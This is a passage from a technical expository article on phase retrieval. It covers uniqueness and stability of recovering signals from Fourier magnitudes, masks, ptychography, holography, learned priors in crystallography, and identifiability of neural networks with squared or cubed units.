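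Extra dimensions can make it harder to identify a convex shape from its magnitudes. Xia and Xu recount that Gennadiy Averkov and Gabriele Bianchi proved that the magnitudes determine every shape in the plane that is known to be convex. Bianchi proved the same for convex polyhedra in three dimensions, but found counterexamples in four or more. One four-dimensional counterexample consists of all points whose first two coordinates lie in one triangle and whose last two lie in another. Reflecting only the second triangle through a point changes the overall shape but not the magnitudes. This construction works only if both factors change shape under such a reflection, and in fewer than four dimensions one of them would have to be an interval, which doesn't. Whether the magnitudes determine every convex body in three dimensions is still open.

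### Low dimension without zeros

A few numbers are enough to describe a sparse signal or a union of intervals. Bendory, Dym and colleagues (2025) prove in *Phase Retrieval with Semi-algebraic and ReLU Neural Network Priors* that, for almost all classes of real signals, the only property that matters for phase retrieval is how many numbers it takes to describe a signal in the class.

The observer has only the N magnitudes of the ordinary discrete Fourier transform of a signal with N entries, without oversampling. For real signals, frequencies k and N − k have the same magnitude, so only about N/2 of these numbers are different. Suppose the candidate signals form a set of dimension M defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and a generic linear map, meaning almost any invertible N × N matrix, is applied to the whole set. Up to sign, the magnitudes then determine almost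 every signal in the resulting set if N ≥ 2M, and every signal in it if N ≥ 4M. For signals with 1,000 entries, the set of candidates can have dimension up to 500 for the first guarantee and 250 for the second. If the map has to be a rotation, which preserves distances and angles, N must be larger by 2.

The proof counts dimensions. For two candidates x and y that differ by more than a sign, a matrix A is called bad if Ax and Ay have the same Fourier magnitudes. The N × N matrices form a space of dimension N². When N is even, there are N/2 + 1 different magnitudes, and each gives one equation that a bad matrix must satisfy. When A is written in a Fourier basis, each equation involves a different row, so each removes at least one dimension. The bad matrices for this pair therefore have dimension at most N² − (N/2 + 1).

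There are many pairs to consider, and together they form a set of dimension 2M. The matrices that are bad for at least one pair have dimension at most

N² − (N/2 + 1) + 2M.

If N ≥ 4M, this is less than N², so almost every matrix is bad for no pair, and the magnitudes distinguish all the candidates. If 2M ≤ N < 4M, a typical matrix may be bad for some pairs, but those pairs form a set of dimension less than M. The candidates in them are therefore a negligible part of an M-dimensional set, and the magnitudes distinguish almost every candidate from all the others.

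This count doesn't require any entry to be zero, so it also covers the outputs of a ReLU generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a signal such as an image. Because the network is built from linear layers and ReLUs, its outputs lie in a set made of finitely many flat pieces, with dimension at most the width of the narrowest layer. A network that generates signals of 1,000 entries from 100 inputs easily meets both conditions. The theorem applies to an observer who knows the network and wants to find one of its outputs, so it doesn't cover recovering the weights of an unknown network.

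The theorem applies to a "generic" linear map, which means almost every one, so a particular set of candidates might be an exception. For example, suppose the candidates are all the multiples of (1, 3) and (3, 1). Then M = 1 and N = 2, so the first condition holds, yet each multiple of (1, 3) has the same magnitudes as a multiple of (3, 1). A linear map that keeps (1, 3) fixed and moves (3, 1) to (3, 1.1) removes the ambiguity, because the two magnitudes are in the ratio 2 to 1 for multiples of (1, 3) and 4.1 to 1.9 for multiples of (3, 1.1).

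Ordinary sparse signals are also an exception. Shifting a sparse signal cyclically or reversing it gives another sparse signal with the same magnitudes, so the magnitudes can't determine the signal up to sign alone. A generic rotation of the whole set removes this ambiguity, but the rotated signals are no longer sparse in the usual sense. For sparse signals without rotation or oversampling, there is only a conjecture by Bendory and Edidin, which they verified in a limited number of cases.

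Bendory, Dym and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild for a trained generative network, because a small perturbation of its last layer is enough to satisfy it. But the guarantee then applies to the perturbed network. If the original network could produce two different signals with the same magnitudes, then after a tiny perturbation those magnitudes would still be too close for a real detector to distinguish.

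### One known entry

Some information can serve as either a restriction or a measurement. For example, an observer might know one entry of a signal in advance or might measure it. Bendory, Beinert and Eldar report that the Fourier magnitudes and the value of any one entry determine almost every complex one-dimensional signal, except that the reversal remains possible if the entry is the middle one. In wavefront sensing and laser optics, experimenters can often measure the magnitude of the light both at the object and far from it.

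For almost every signal, the Fourier magnitudes and the magnitude of a single entry determine the signal up to a common phase and, if that entry is the middle one, reversal. Root flipping gives sixteen signals with the same Fourier magnitudes as (1, 0, −2, 0, −2), counting reversals separately and ignoring common phases. Only the original has a first entry of magnitude 1, so measuring that magnitude identifies it. Four of the others have a first entry of magnitude √2, so the same measurement would not distinguish between them. The theorem covers every signal only if the exact values of the signal's whole first half are known. Bendory, Beinert and Eldar add that no known algorithm uses a few known entries to find the rest efficiently and stably.

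Measuring every entry's magnitude doesn't remove every exception either. In 1933 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli asked whether the probability distributions of a particle's position and momentum determine its wave function, or equivalently whether a function's magnitudes and Fourier magnitudes determine it. They do not. The signals (1, i, 1) and (1, −i, 1) have the same magnitude at every entry and at every frequency, but multiplying by a common phase can't turn one into the other. These signals are conjugate reversals of each other, but Grohs and colleagues describe infinitely many pairs that are not.

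### Masks

A mask multiplies each entry of the object by a known factor before the Fourier transform. Experimenters can apply masks by putting a patterned plate behind the object, passing the incoming beam through a grating, or illuminating the object from several angles. Each mask gives a new set of Fourier magnitudes.

Two masks are enough to determine every signal whose first entry is not zero, up to a common phase. One mask lets everything through, and the other blocks only the first entry. The autocorrelation of the full signal at lag m contains the product x̄₀xₘ, along with products that don't involve the first entry. Blocking the first entry removes only x̄₀xₘ, so subtracting the second autocorrelation from the first gives

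x̄₀x₀, x̄₀x₁, x̄₀x₂, and so on.

This is the whole signal multiplied by x̄₀. The first number is |x₀|², so dividing the list by |x₀| leaves the signal multiplied by a common phase.

The signals in the worked pair, (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3), both have the autocorrelation 9, 0, 2, 0, −2. Blocking the first entry changes this to 8, 0, 4, 0, 0 for the first signal and to about 8.46, 0, 2.73, 0, 0 for the second. Subtracting the new autocorrelation from the original gives 1, 0, −2, 0, −2 for the first signal, which is the signal itself. For the second, it gives about 0.54, 0, −0.73, 0, −2, and dividing by 0.73 gives the signal with its signs reversed.

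Oversampling could not distinguish these two signals, because taking more samples of an already complete measurement does not change its fibre. Nine magnitudes measured with the first entry blocked do distinguish them, because the fibre of this new measurement shares only one signal with the original fibre, up to a common phase.

A different measurement does not always add information. If the first entry is zero, blocking it changes nothing and the two fibres are the same. If the entry is close to zero, the method divides small, noisy differences by a small number.

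Many other pairs of masks work for almost every signal. Bendory, Beinert and Eldar require that each entry pass through at least one mask and that at least one entry pass through both. As stated, these conditions would allow using the same mask twice, which adds no information, so the masks must also differ in a way that affects the data.

Three masks can measure the missing phases more directly. The first leaves the signal unchanged. The second adds to the signal's Fourier transform a copy shifted by s frequencies, and the third does the same but also rotates the copy's phase by a quarter-turn. The resulting intensities give the cosine and sine of the phase difference between frequencies k and k − s. If s and the number of frequencies N have no common factor, steps of size s reach every frequency, so the observer can work out every phase relative to the first. Otherwise, the frequencies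 split into groups whose phases relative to one another remain unknown. The method also requires every Fourier value to be nonzero, because a zero has no phase and would interrupt the sequence of comparisons. *On Fourier Phase Retrieval from Differential Intensity Measurements* (2026) studies a related approach for wavefront sensors, in which the mask varies smoothly over time and the data include how the intensity changes.

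Random masks generally require more measurements than these carefully chosen ones. *PhaseLift for Coded Diffraction Patterns* (2026) concerns an algorithm that treats the products of all pairs of entries as the unknowns, which makes the equations linear. Gross, Krahmer and Kueng had already shown that for a signal of n entries, a number of random masks proportional to (log n)² is enough for this algorithm. They also showed that if the masks block entries at random, every method needs at least a number of masks proportional to log n, because with fewer, some entry might never get through. If each mask blocks half the entries, about one entry in a million is still unseen after 20 masks.

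Random masks also work for the exceptions to Hayes's theorem, such as images made of repeated parts, because the randomness is in the experiment and not in the image. Grohs and colleagues cite a proof by Albert Fannjiang that, under a weak condition on the support, suitable random masks give uniqueness with probability one for any fixed image. The image with rows (1, 3) and (2, 6) has the same Fourier magnitudes as the image with those rows swapped. A mask that doubles the lower right pixel changes the first image's rows to (1, 3) and (2, 12) and the second's to (2, 6) and (1, 6), and the Fourier magnitudes then differ.

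A laboratory can also combine the two remedies. *Image Priors for Single-Shot Coded Diffraction Phase Retrieval* (2026) describes an experiment with a single mask. A 532-nanometre laser beam reflects off a programmable screen that displays the sum of a diffuser pattern and the object. A lens then performs the Fourier transform, and a camera records the intensity. The method needs only one exposure because it adds prior knowledge of what images usually look like.

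### Ptychography and holography

Ptychography, which Walter Hoppe proposed in the 1960s, uses one mask in many positions. The experimenter illuminates a small patch of the object, records its diffraction pattern, moves the beam a short distance and repeats. The patches must overlap so that neighbouring solutions must match in the region they share. Without overlap, each pattern would be a separate phase-retrieval problem, and even a perfect solution to each would leave the relative phases of the patches unknown.

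An empty stretch of the object can break this link. Suppose the beam covers three entries at a time and the object is (1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5). No position of the beam covers non-zero entries on both sides of the gap, so changing 2 and 5 to −2 and −5 leaves all the patterns unchanged. An ordinary diffraction pattern of the whole object would change, because the object's autocorrelation at lag 4 goes from 6 to −6. Ptychographic patterns therefore don't always contain all the information in an ordinary diffraction pattern.

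A broader beam solves the problem of the gap. Grohs and colleagues prove that if the mask can extend over the whole signal and has random entries, then with probability one the patterns from all its positions determine every signal up to a common phase. The proof gives a formula for the signal, as the proof for the two masks did.

Holography, which Dennis Gabor invented in 1947, adds a known wave to the unknown one instead of multiplying the object by a mask. The detector still records only intensity, but the intensity now depends on the relative phase of the two waves. In the simplest case, the reference is a single bright point away from the object. If the object is (a, b) and the reference has brightness 1, the combined signal could be (1, 0, a, b). Its autocorrelation is āb at lag 1, a at lag 2 and b at lag 3, so the last two values are the object itself. In general, this works only if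 the reference is far enough away that its products with the object do not overlap with the object's own autocorrelation.

The ordinary two-point transform gave the magnitudes 4 and 2 for each of the signals (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2 + i, 2 − i). The hologram distinguishes all three, even though (3, 1) is just (1, 3) reversed. A reference at a known position therefore also removes trivial ambiguities, which ordinary Fourier magnitudes cannot do, however many are measured.

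The reference can even touch the object if its brightness exceeds the sum of the magnitudes of all the other entries. Every root of the combined polynomial then lies outside the unit circle. Flipping any root would move it inside, so no other object with the same reference and the same limit on its total brightness can match the data. For functions of a continuous variable, Grohs and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong point reference also makes the recovery stable.

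A more complicated reference next to the object may not be enough. The signals 1101110101101 and 1101011011101 from the previous section have the same magnitudes and both begin with 1101. If 1101 is the known reference, the objects 110101101 and 011011101 produce the same hologram. Novikov and Xu found that their method of building pairs also gives examples with a known background, which settled an old open question relevant to Fourier holography.

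In practice, X-ray holography can still need a restriction. *Holographic X-ray Phase Contrast Imaging with Partial Coherence* (2026) lists several ambiguities that remain when the beam is not perfectly coherent. The first is a common phase shift. The second is a sudden jump by a full turn of phase in part of the sample, which an observer can exclude by assuming that the phase varies continuously. A third comes from a symmetry related to the reversal of ordinary phase retrieval. The paper's uniqueness theorem relies on a condition that can be checked by anyone who knows a bound on the sample's support, but for a given beam, the theorem then covers samples only half as large.

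## Numerical and laboratory evidence: a unique answer can still be out of reach

A uniqueness theorem assumes exact magnitudes, but an experimenter has rounded, noisy ones and also needs a way to compute the object from them. Grohs and colleagues therefore treat uniqueness and stability as separate requirements of a well-posed problem. Phase retrieval with a known support is often unstable even where Hayes's theorem guarantees a single answer. The same could be true of networks, where we might not be able to find the weights from outputs recorded to a few digits even if exact outputs provably determine them.

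### A torus and a flat subspace

The images with the measured magnitudes form a torus, and the images that satisfy the support constraint form a flat subspace. The true image lies where the two sets intersect. Barnett and colleagues show that stability depends on how they intersect.

Two curves in a plane show why. If they cross at an angle, the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from the crossing, but if they only touch, as a parabola touches its tangent, it grows with the square of that distance. When they only touch, a point on one curve 0.01 from the contact is about 0.0001 from the other, so an observer whose data are accurate to 0.0001 can't rule it out as the point where the curves meet.

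In many dimensions, the crossing is transversal if the torus's tangent space, its best flat approximation at that point, meets the support subspace only there. Barnett and colleagues proved that, provided no measured magnitude is zero, small data errors cause at most proportional image errors if and only if the crossing is transversal. If it is not transversal, the best general bound on the image error is proportional to the square root of the data error (Hölder continuity with exponent 1/2). The image then generally has at most half as many correct digits as the data, for example three digits from data good to six.

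The directions tangent to the torus have a simple form. Shift the image some number of pixels one way, shift it equally far the other way, and subtract one copy from the other. If the support estimate has room for both copies, adding a little of this difference to the image violates no constraint and barely changes the data. Suppose that the true signal is (0, 1, 3, 0) and that the observer knows only that it fits into these four places. The difference between its shifted copies is (1, 3, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 3) = (1, 3, −1, −3), and adding t times this difference to the signal gives

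(t, 1 + 3t, 3 − t, −3t).

The autocorrelation of the new signal is 10 + 20t², 3 + 3t², −10t², −3t², compared with 10, 3, 0, 0 for the true signal. With t = 0.01, the signal's entries change by up to 0.03, but the autocorrelation values change by at most 0.002.

If the support estimate for an image is p pixels too wide on every side, there are at least 2p(p + 1) independent directions of this kind, which gives 4 when p = 1 and 24 when p = 3. Support estimates in practice usually have some margin, so the crossing is typically not transversal.

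Knowing the support exactly isn't always enough either. On a 64 by 64 grid, Barnett and colleagues found no such directions for sharp-edged discs with exactly known support, but between 18 and 85 after they smoothed the discs with Gaussian blurs of increasing width. A Gaussian is symmetric under reversal, and symmetric patterns have many tangent directions that stay inside their own support. Any image blurred by such a pattern inherits them. Experimenters often multiply their data by a smooth cut-off to suppress noise. This blurs the image in the same way, so it may make the phases harder to recover.

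### Different images with matching data

The square-root law describes images close to the true one, but a very different image can also fit the data. Barnett and colleagues flipped a factor to build two non-negative images on a 512 by 512 grid with identical supports and the same magnitudes. Treated as lists of pixel values, the images are separated by about 48 per cent of the length of either one, or about 18 per cent after the best possible shift or reversal. Both look ordinary. Formally unique images lie arbitrarily close to any such pair, so generic uniqueness can be true without determining the image at finite precision.

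Barnett and colleagues also constructed a pair without using factors. They added together four wave patterns whose Fourier transforms occupy separate regions, so that only one pattern contributes noticeably at any frequency. Shifting one pattern changes the phases in its own region and leaves all the magnitudes almost unchanged. They shifted three of the four by eight pixels along one or both axes, and the Fourier magnitudes of the two resulting images agreed to about 15 decimal places. They concede that this example is somewhat pathological, because an observer would see separate islands in the diffraction pattern and suspect a problem. The first pair has no such warning sign. Barnett and colleagues left open how common near-ambiguous images are and how to tell whether a given data set has only one answer at a given precision.

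Islands also cause a more general instability. When an object has two parts, f and h, and each measurement responds to only one of them, f + h and f − h give identical data, as in the ptychography example with a gap. If some measurements respond faintly to both parts, the data for f + h and f − h differ only through a small cross term, the product of the two responses.

A function of a continuous variable has infinitely many degrees of freedom, which allows pairs with ever fainter cross terms. Cahill, Casazza and Daubechies proved in 2016 that phase retrieval in infinite dimensions is never uniformly stable for a broad class of linear measurements followed by the loss of phase. This means that no single constant limits the ratio of image error to data error for all objects. In finitely many dimensions, such a constant exists if the magnitudes determine every object up to a common phase, but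 it can grow very quickly with the resolution. Ordinary Fourier magnitudes with a support constraint leave some objects undetermined, so they lack even this guarantee.

### What experiments and algorithms achieve

People have nevertheless recovered many images from magnitudes. Miao, Charalambous, Kirz and colleagues (1999), in *Extending the methodology of X-ray crystallography*, produced the first image from the X-ray diffraction pattern of a non-crystalline sample, an array of tiny gold dots. They used soft X-rays at the National Synchrotron Light Source. Following a 1952 suggestion by Sayre, who was on the team, they sampled the continuous pattern finely and used the knowledge that the dots occupied a limited region. The resolution was 75 nanometres, which Service (1999), in *Look Ma, no crystals*, described as coarser than crystallography but finer than the best optical microscopes. Metal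 dots also have sharp edges, which is the favourable case in the calculations by Barnett and colleagues.

The method has since become a standard tool. Diffractive imaging and ptychography now cover nine orders of magnitude in length, according to the research centre STROBE's summary of a 2025 review by Miao. Much of this success depends on richer data than a single diffraction pattern. Barnett and colleagues note that iterative algorithms converge quickly on ptychographic data.

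The basic iterative algorithm starts from a guess, computes its Fourier transform, keeps the phases, replaces the magnitudes with the measured ones and transforms back. It then sets everything outside the support to zero and repeats. Barnett and colleagues report that this rarely, if ever, finds a solution, because it settles where the torus and the support subspace come close without meeting. For pixels outside the support, Fienup's hybrid input-output algorithm takes the value from the previous round and subtracts a multiple of the new one, which lets the search leave such false solutions. Grohs and colleagues say these methods have had great empirical success but are not guaranteed to converge.

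Barnett and colleagues tested a version of the hybrid algorithm on noiseless data from 256 by 256 grids, using 50 random starts per image and 10,000 rounds per start. For a sharp-edged image whose support was known to within one pixel, essentially every run converged. With a margin of three pixels, all but one stalled. The exception converged to a copy of the image shifted into a corner of the allowed region, where the crossing is transversal. For an image smoothed with a Gaussian, 48 of the 50 runs stalled even with the one-pixel margin.

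Most runs on the smoothed image stalled with a true error near 0.1, even though the residual, the remaining disagreement between the measured magnitudes and the support constraint, was about 0.0001. An experimenter sees only the residual, so a good fit to the data can be misleading. Requiring the image to be non-negative helped, but runs on Gaussian-smoothed images still stalled. When Barnett and colleagues simulated cutting a soft object along a sharp, known edge, or placing a hard object of known shape beside it, the best of 20 runs in each case converged. With a looser estimate of the relevant outline, the difficulty returned.

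Wang, Sun and Fleischer (2020) view the hybrid algorithm more favourably in *When deep denoising meets iterative phase retrieval*, saying that it generally reaches the correct image from random starts if the data are clean. The difference may be due to their test images, which filled a square whose outline the algorithm knew exactly, close to the easy case above. They focused on noise, which makes the algorithm oscillate between ambiguous solutions. Adding a neural network trained to remove noise from natural images improved reconstructions from noisy data and removed the stripes that the hybrid algorithm sometimes leaves when it stalls.

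### Learned priors: how much comes from the data?

A network can also be trained to map magnitudes directly to images, but in an ambiguous problem one input has several correct answers. Training to minimise squared error then favours their average. In the two-entry example, the average of (1, 3) and (3, 1) is (2, 2), whose magnitudes are 4 and 0 instead of the measured 4 and 2. *CNet* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a solver that alternated between restoring the measured magnitudes and applying a learned correction. The lopsided support ruled out shifts and reversals, but the reconstructions still drifted towards blurry averages. Their mean correlation with the true objects was about 0.52, and almost none reached 0.9.

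Crystallographers have had more success with learned priors, and they also depend on priors more, because Bragg peaks alone are compatible with a continuum of images. Their classical direct methods rely on the fact that crystals consist of separate atoms. Take three peaks at positions h, k and h + k. The combination of phases

Φ = φ(h) + φ(k) − φ(h + k)

does not depend on where one places the origin of the crystal's repeating unit. Its probability is roughly proportional to e^(κ cos Φ), where κ is larger for stronger peaks, so Φ is probably close to zero when all three are strong. Many overlapping triplets together can determine the phases. The statistics become less reliable when the data no longer resolve individual atoms, at about 1.2 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre).

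Larsen, Rekis and Madsen (2024), in *PhAI*, showed that a network could replace these statistics. They trained it on about 48 million artificial structures, and it recovered phases at a resolution of only 2 ångströms, using 10 to 20 per cent of the data that direct methods need. Physics Today's *AI can solve the crystallographic phase problem* (2024) reported correct structures for all 2,300 real test cases. These crystals had small repeating units and a symmetry that restricts every phase to 0 or 180 degrees, so the network only had to choose signs.

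Later experiments let us separate the prior's contribution from the data's. In *The AI-based phase-seeding (AI-PhaSeed) method*, Carrozzini, Fedele and colleagues (2025) used PhAI to supply phases for roughly 1,000 peaks in each of 1,505 larger crystals. They gave the other peaks random phases and refined everything with conventional software and the measured magnitudes. This solved 86.7 per cent of the structures. Replacing PhAI's phases with random ones solved 84.3 per cent, and replacing them with the true phases solved 97.1 per cent. Direct methods solved 99.1 per cent. With high-resolution data, the network therefore added little beyond the measurements and conventional refinement. Its phases were more useful when the researchers discarded the finest data. At resolutions of about 1.4 ångströms and coarser, combining them with direct methods worked better than direct methods alone.

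Melgalvis and Rekis (2026), in *On artificial crystal structure generation for solving the phase problem*, instead kept PhAI's design and changed the structures in its training set. For small crystals, the choice of training structures hardly mattered unless all the atoms were identical. On 5,000 real crystals with larger repeating units, a network trained on randomly placed atoms in boxes with random side lengths solved 52 per cent, while one trained on molecule-like clusters in boxes whose volumes followed the distribution in real crystals solved 86 per cent. Both were tested on the same data, so the difference of 34 percentage points came from the prior. For each crystal, they counted the best of several runs, chosen by comparison with the known structure. They justify this by arguing that wrong phases usually give a chemically implausible structure, which a crystallographer would notice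 without knowing the answer.

The prior matters more as the data get worse. *Generative crystallographic phasing through invariant relationships* introduced PhiGen, a network that starts from random phases and revises them using learned statistics of the triplets. On 1,150 artificial organic crystals with complete data at 1 ångström, PhiGen and two conventional programs each succeeded in more than 97 per cent of cases. At 2 ångströms, PhiGen succeeded in 85.7 per cent and the conventional programs in 25.8 and 10.5 per cent. The coarser data evidently still favoured the right phases, but only when combined with prior knowledge of what such crystals look like. The researchers trained a separate network for each type of degraded data, using artificial structures of the same kind as those in the test set.

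Some methods add more specific knowledge. *Completion of partial structures using Patterson maps* (Pan, 2025) describes a network that combines a crystal's autocorrelation, called a Patterson map, with incomplete protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In tests on small protein fragments in hypothetical crystals, the network improved the phases and filled in missing parts. *XDXD* (2025) describes a network that generates several complete atomic structures from low-resolution data and ranks them by how well they agree with the measurements. Ranking can rule out structures that fit badly, but it can't choose between structures that fit equally well.

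PhiGen's outputs illustrate that limit. The network keeps the measured magnitudes fixed, so a wrong set of phases fits them as well as the right one. In a simulated test on ZSM-25, a zeolite (a porous mineral-like crystal) with more than 4,500 framework atoms in its repeating unit, three of four outputs at 3 ångströms had correlations of about 0.8 with the true map, and the fourth had 0.06. On experimental data, one output in four was useful for ZSM-25 and one in 40 for another zeolite, TNU-9.

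The researchers then used conventional software to extend the phases to finer data that PhiGen had not used. Extending the good ZSM-25 output produced a map that had a correlation of 0.91 and resolved all 16 independent silicon-type sites. In the simulated test, extending the bad output failed. Finer measurements can show that a guess is wrong even when it fits the coarse ones perfectly, although the researchers judged success by comparison with known structures. A crystallographer with only the 3-ångström data would have to choose among the outputs by chemical plausibility, which is again prior knowledge.

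## Where the two problems coincide: networks with absolute-value or squared units

Finding the weights of a network with a single absolute-value unit is literally a phase-retrieval problem. The unit multiplies each of the d real numbers in an input x by the corresponding weight in a vector w, adds the products and outputs the absolute value of the sum, |w·x|. Someone who chooses inputs and reads outputs learns the size of w·x from each output, but not its sign. Mathematicians call the task of finding w from these outputs generalised phase retrieval. Recovering a signal from its Fourier magnitudes is the special case in which the inputs are the waves of a Fourier transform. A unit that squares w·x poses the same problem, since either output can be computed from the other.

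No input distinguishes w from −w. With enough suitable inputs, this sign is the only ambiguity.

### Which inputs are enough

For example, when d = 2, the weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) both give outputs 1 and 2 on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their outputs differ on the input (1, 1), where (1, 2) gives 3 and (1, −2) gives 1.

The general condition is the complement property: however the inputs are divided into two groups, at least one group spans the whole d-dimensional space. Grohs and colleagues give a short proof that real weights are determined up to sign exactly when the inputs have this property. Suppose the inputs have it, and that w and w′ give the same output for every input. Then each input x satisfies either w·x = w′·x or w·x = −w′·x. Let group A contain the inputs that satisfy the first equation, and group B the rest. Then w − w′ is orthogonal to everything in A, and w + w′ is orthogonal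 to everything in B. One of the groups spans the space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to every member of a spanning group. So either w − w′ or w + w′ is zero, which means w′ is w or −w.

If the property fails, the inputs can be divided into two groups, neither of which spans the space. There is then a non-zero vector u orthogonal to one group and a non-zero vector v orthogonal to the other, and the weights u + v and u − v give the same outputs. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), we can take u = (0, 2) and v = (1, 0). Then u + v is (1, 2) and u − v is (−1, 2), which is (1, −2) with its signs reversed.

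Any 2d − 2 inputs can be split into two groups of d − 1, both too small to span the space. However 2d − 1 inputs are split, one group has at least d members, and d inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution span the space with probability one. So 2d − 1 generic inputs (1,999 for a unit with 1,000 weights) determine every real weight vector up to sign, and no smaller set fixed in advance does.

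The property guarantees uniqueness but not a useful degree of stability. It still holds if (1, 0.01) replaces (1, 1), but the outputs for (1, 2) and (1, −2) become 1.02 and 0.98, so modest noise could hide the difference.

Fewer inputs suffice for most weights. Király and Ehler (2014) report in *The Algebraic Approach to Phase Retrieval* that d + 1 generic inputs determine almost every real weight vector. Their example for d = 3 uses the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). These inputs fail to determine the weights when two weights cancel and the third is non-zero. For example, the weight vectors (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 2) both give 1, 1, 2 and 2. A fifth input, (1, 2, 3), gives 5 for the first vector and 7 for the second, and the five inputs together have the complement property. Such exceptions deserve some attention because a unit that subtracts one input from another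 has weights that cancel.

Unlike most experimenters with a diffraction pattern, someone who queries a network can choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs, so d + 1 inputs are enough to recover any weight vector up to an overall sign. The first d inputs each switch on one entry, and together they give the size of every weight. The last input scales the entries so that their contributions to the sum are ±1, ±2, ±4 and so on. Each pattern of signs then gives a different output, except that reversing every sign leaves the output unchanged. With 100 weights, though, that last output would have to be read to about 30 digits.

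These small numbers are enough because generic inputs give more information than Fourier measurements, for which no number of frequencies was enough to recover a one-dimensional signal. A squared output is a weighted sum of the products of pairs of weights, and a vector of d real weights has d(d + 1)/2 such products. Fourier magnitudes give only d combinations of these products, the autocorrelation, which stays the same when roots are flipped. Generic inputs give many more. An observer who can feed a network any input is therefore better placed than a crystallographer, but one who can only use a narrow family of inputs may not be.

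### Complex weights and random inputs

With complex weights, the missing sign becomes a missing phase, and the complement property is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the property, yet they give the same outputs for the weights (1, i) and (1, −i). Adding more real inputs would not help, because any real input gives the same output for a weight vector and its complex conjugate. The complex input (1, i) does separate these two weight vectors, giving 0 for one and 2 for the other.

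Any 4d − 4 generic complex inputs determine every complex weight vector up to a common phase. Researchers conjectured that no smaller number would work, but Cynthia Vinzant found 11 inputs that suffice for d = 4, where the formula gives 12.

An observer who only wants to recover typical weights needs about half as many inputs. Dong and colleagues summarise the results for random Gaussian inputs, noiseless outputs and large d. An efficient algorithm can do better than guessing once there are more than d inputs. At about 2d, the outputs determine typical weights almost exactly, and the approximate message passing algorithm can find them from about 2.03d. A unit with 1,000 complex weights would therefore need roughly 2,000 inputs for typical weights and 4,000 for a guarantee that covers every possible set of weights. The theory that predicts the algorithm's performance can fail for structured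 inputs such as plain Fourier waves.

The overall sign, though harmless in itself, can cause trouble for a solver that learns from examples. Training with squared error again pushes the network towards the average of the correct answers, which for w and −w is zero. In *Inverse Problems, Deep Learning, and Symmetry Breaking*, Tayal, Lai and colleagues (2020) trained networks to compute a hidden vector from its squared outputs at 4d random inputs. For five hidden numbers and a million examples, a small network had a mean error of 0.0283, no better than with 20,000 examples. When they flipped the signs in the training set so that one chosen entry was always positive, the error fell to 0.0004. Both errors ignore the overall sign.

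### Several squared units

Now let the network have m units and output the sum of their squares:

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)².

Expanding the squares gives a quadratic form, a sum of terms Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. If W is the matrix whose rows are the units' weights, then M = WᵀW, and the outputs depend on the weights only through M. Replacing W with QW, where Q is any rotation or reflection, leaves M unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity.

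The simplest example is

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

A network with one squared unit for each of two inputs is functionally equivalent to one with a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. Rotating by any other angle gives another equivalent network. If the m units have linearly independent weights, the set of equivalent networks (the fibre) has m(m − 1)/2 dimensions, or 4,950 for 100 units. With one unit, the orthogonal matrix Q can only be 1 or −1, so the sign ambiguity of phase retrieval is the smallest case of this rotation ambiguity.

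M is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and each output gives one linear equation for them. That many well-chosen inputs determine M and therefore the output for every other input. For d = 2, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are enough, and d = 100 requires 5,050 inputs. But no number of queries will determine the units, or even how many there are. For example, three units whose weight vectors have squared length 2/3 and point 120 degrees apart also compute x₁² + x₂².

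The rotation matters to someone who wants to know what each unit detects, because the first network has a unit that responds only to x₁ and the second does not. It may not matter to someone who wants to know only which directions in the input space affect the output. For the input (1, 1), the squared values are 1 and 1 in the first network and 2 and 0 in the second. Setting the second unit to zero therefore lowers the first network's output from 2 to 1 but leaves the second network's output at 2, so this intervention distinguishes the networks even though they give the same output for every input.

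A second output, such as x₁² − x₂², can also remove the ambiguity. The units for x₁ and x₂ can produce this output by subtracting their squares instead of adding them. The units for the sum and difference cannot, because x₁² − x₂² is the product of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and no weighted sum of their squares equals their product. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, show that a network with two squared units and two outputs is identifiable up to renumbering and rescaling if the units' input weights are not proportional to each other and the units contribute to the two outputs in different ratios. Like a mask in an optical experiment, the second output helps only if it combines the hidden quantities differently from the first.

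Adding units can bring the ambiguity back. Squares of linear combinations of x₁ and x₂ contain only the terms x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so a layer with two inputs and more than three squared units is never identifiable, however many outputs the network has.

### Why cubes behave differently

If the units cube their sums instead of squaring them, one output is enough to remove the rotation ambiguity. The second derivatives of x₁² + x₂² are the same everywhere, so the observer gets only one matrix from them. The second derivatives of x₁³ + x₂³ form a matrix with 6x₁ and 6x₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its determinant is 36x₁x₂. For any two cubed units with non-proportional weights, the determinant is a constant times (w₁·x)(w₂·x). The observer can compute this determinant from the outputs, and because a polynomial factors in only one way, the factors reveal the units.

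The hidden units can still be renumbered and rescaled. For example, doubling a cubed unit's input weights and dividing its output weight by eight leaves the network's output unchanged. Usevich and colleagues prove a general sufficient condition for identifiability in networks with one hidden layer. With 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, almost every choice of weights is identifiable up to these changes for degree 3 or higher.

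Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) illustrate the change at degree 3 in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, using a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output. The two output weights only rescale the hidden units, so they fixed these and calculated how the outputs at six chosen inputs respond to small changes in the six input weights. With cubed units, every such change affects at least one output to first order, whereas with squared units some changes affect none, as the rotation ambiguity predicts.

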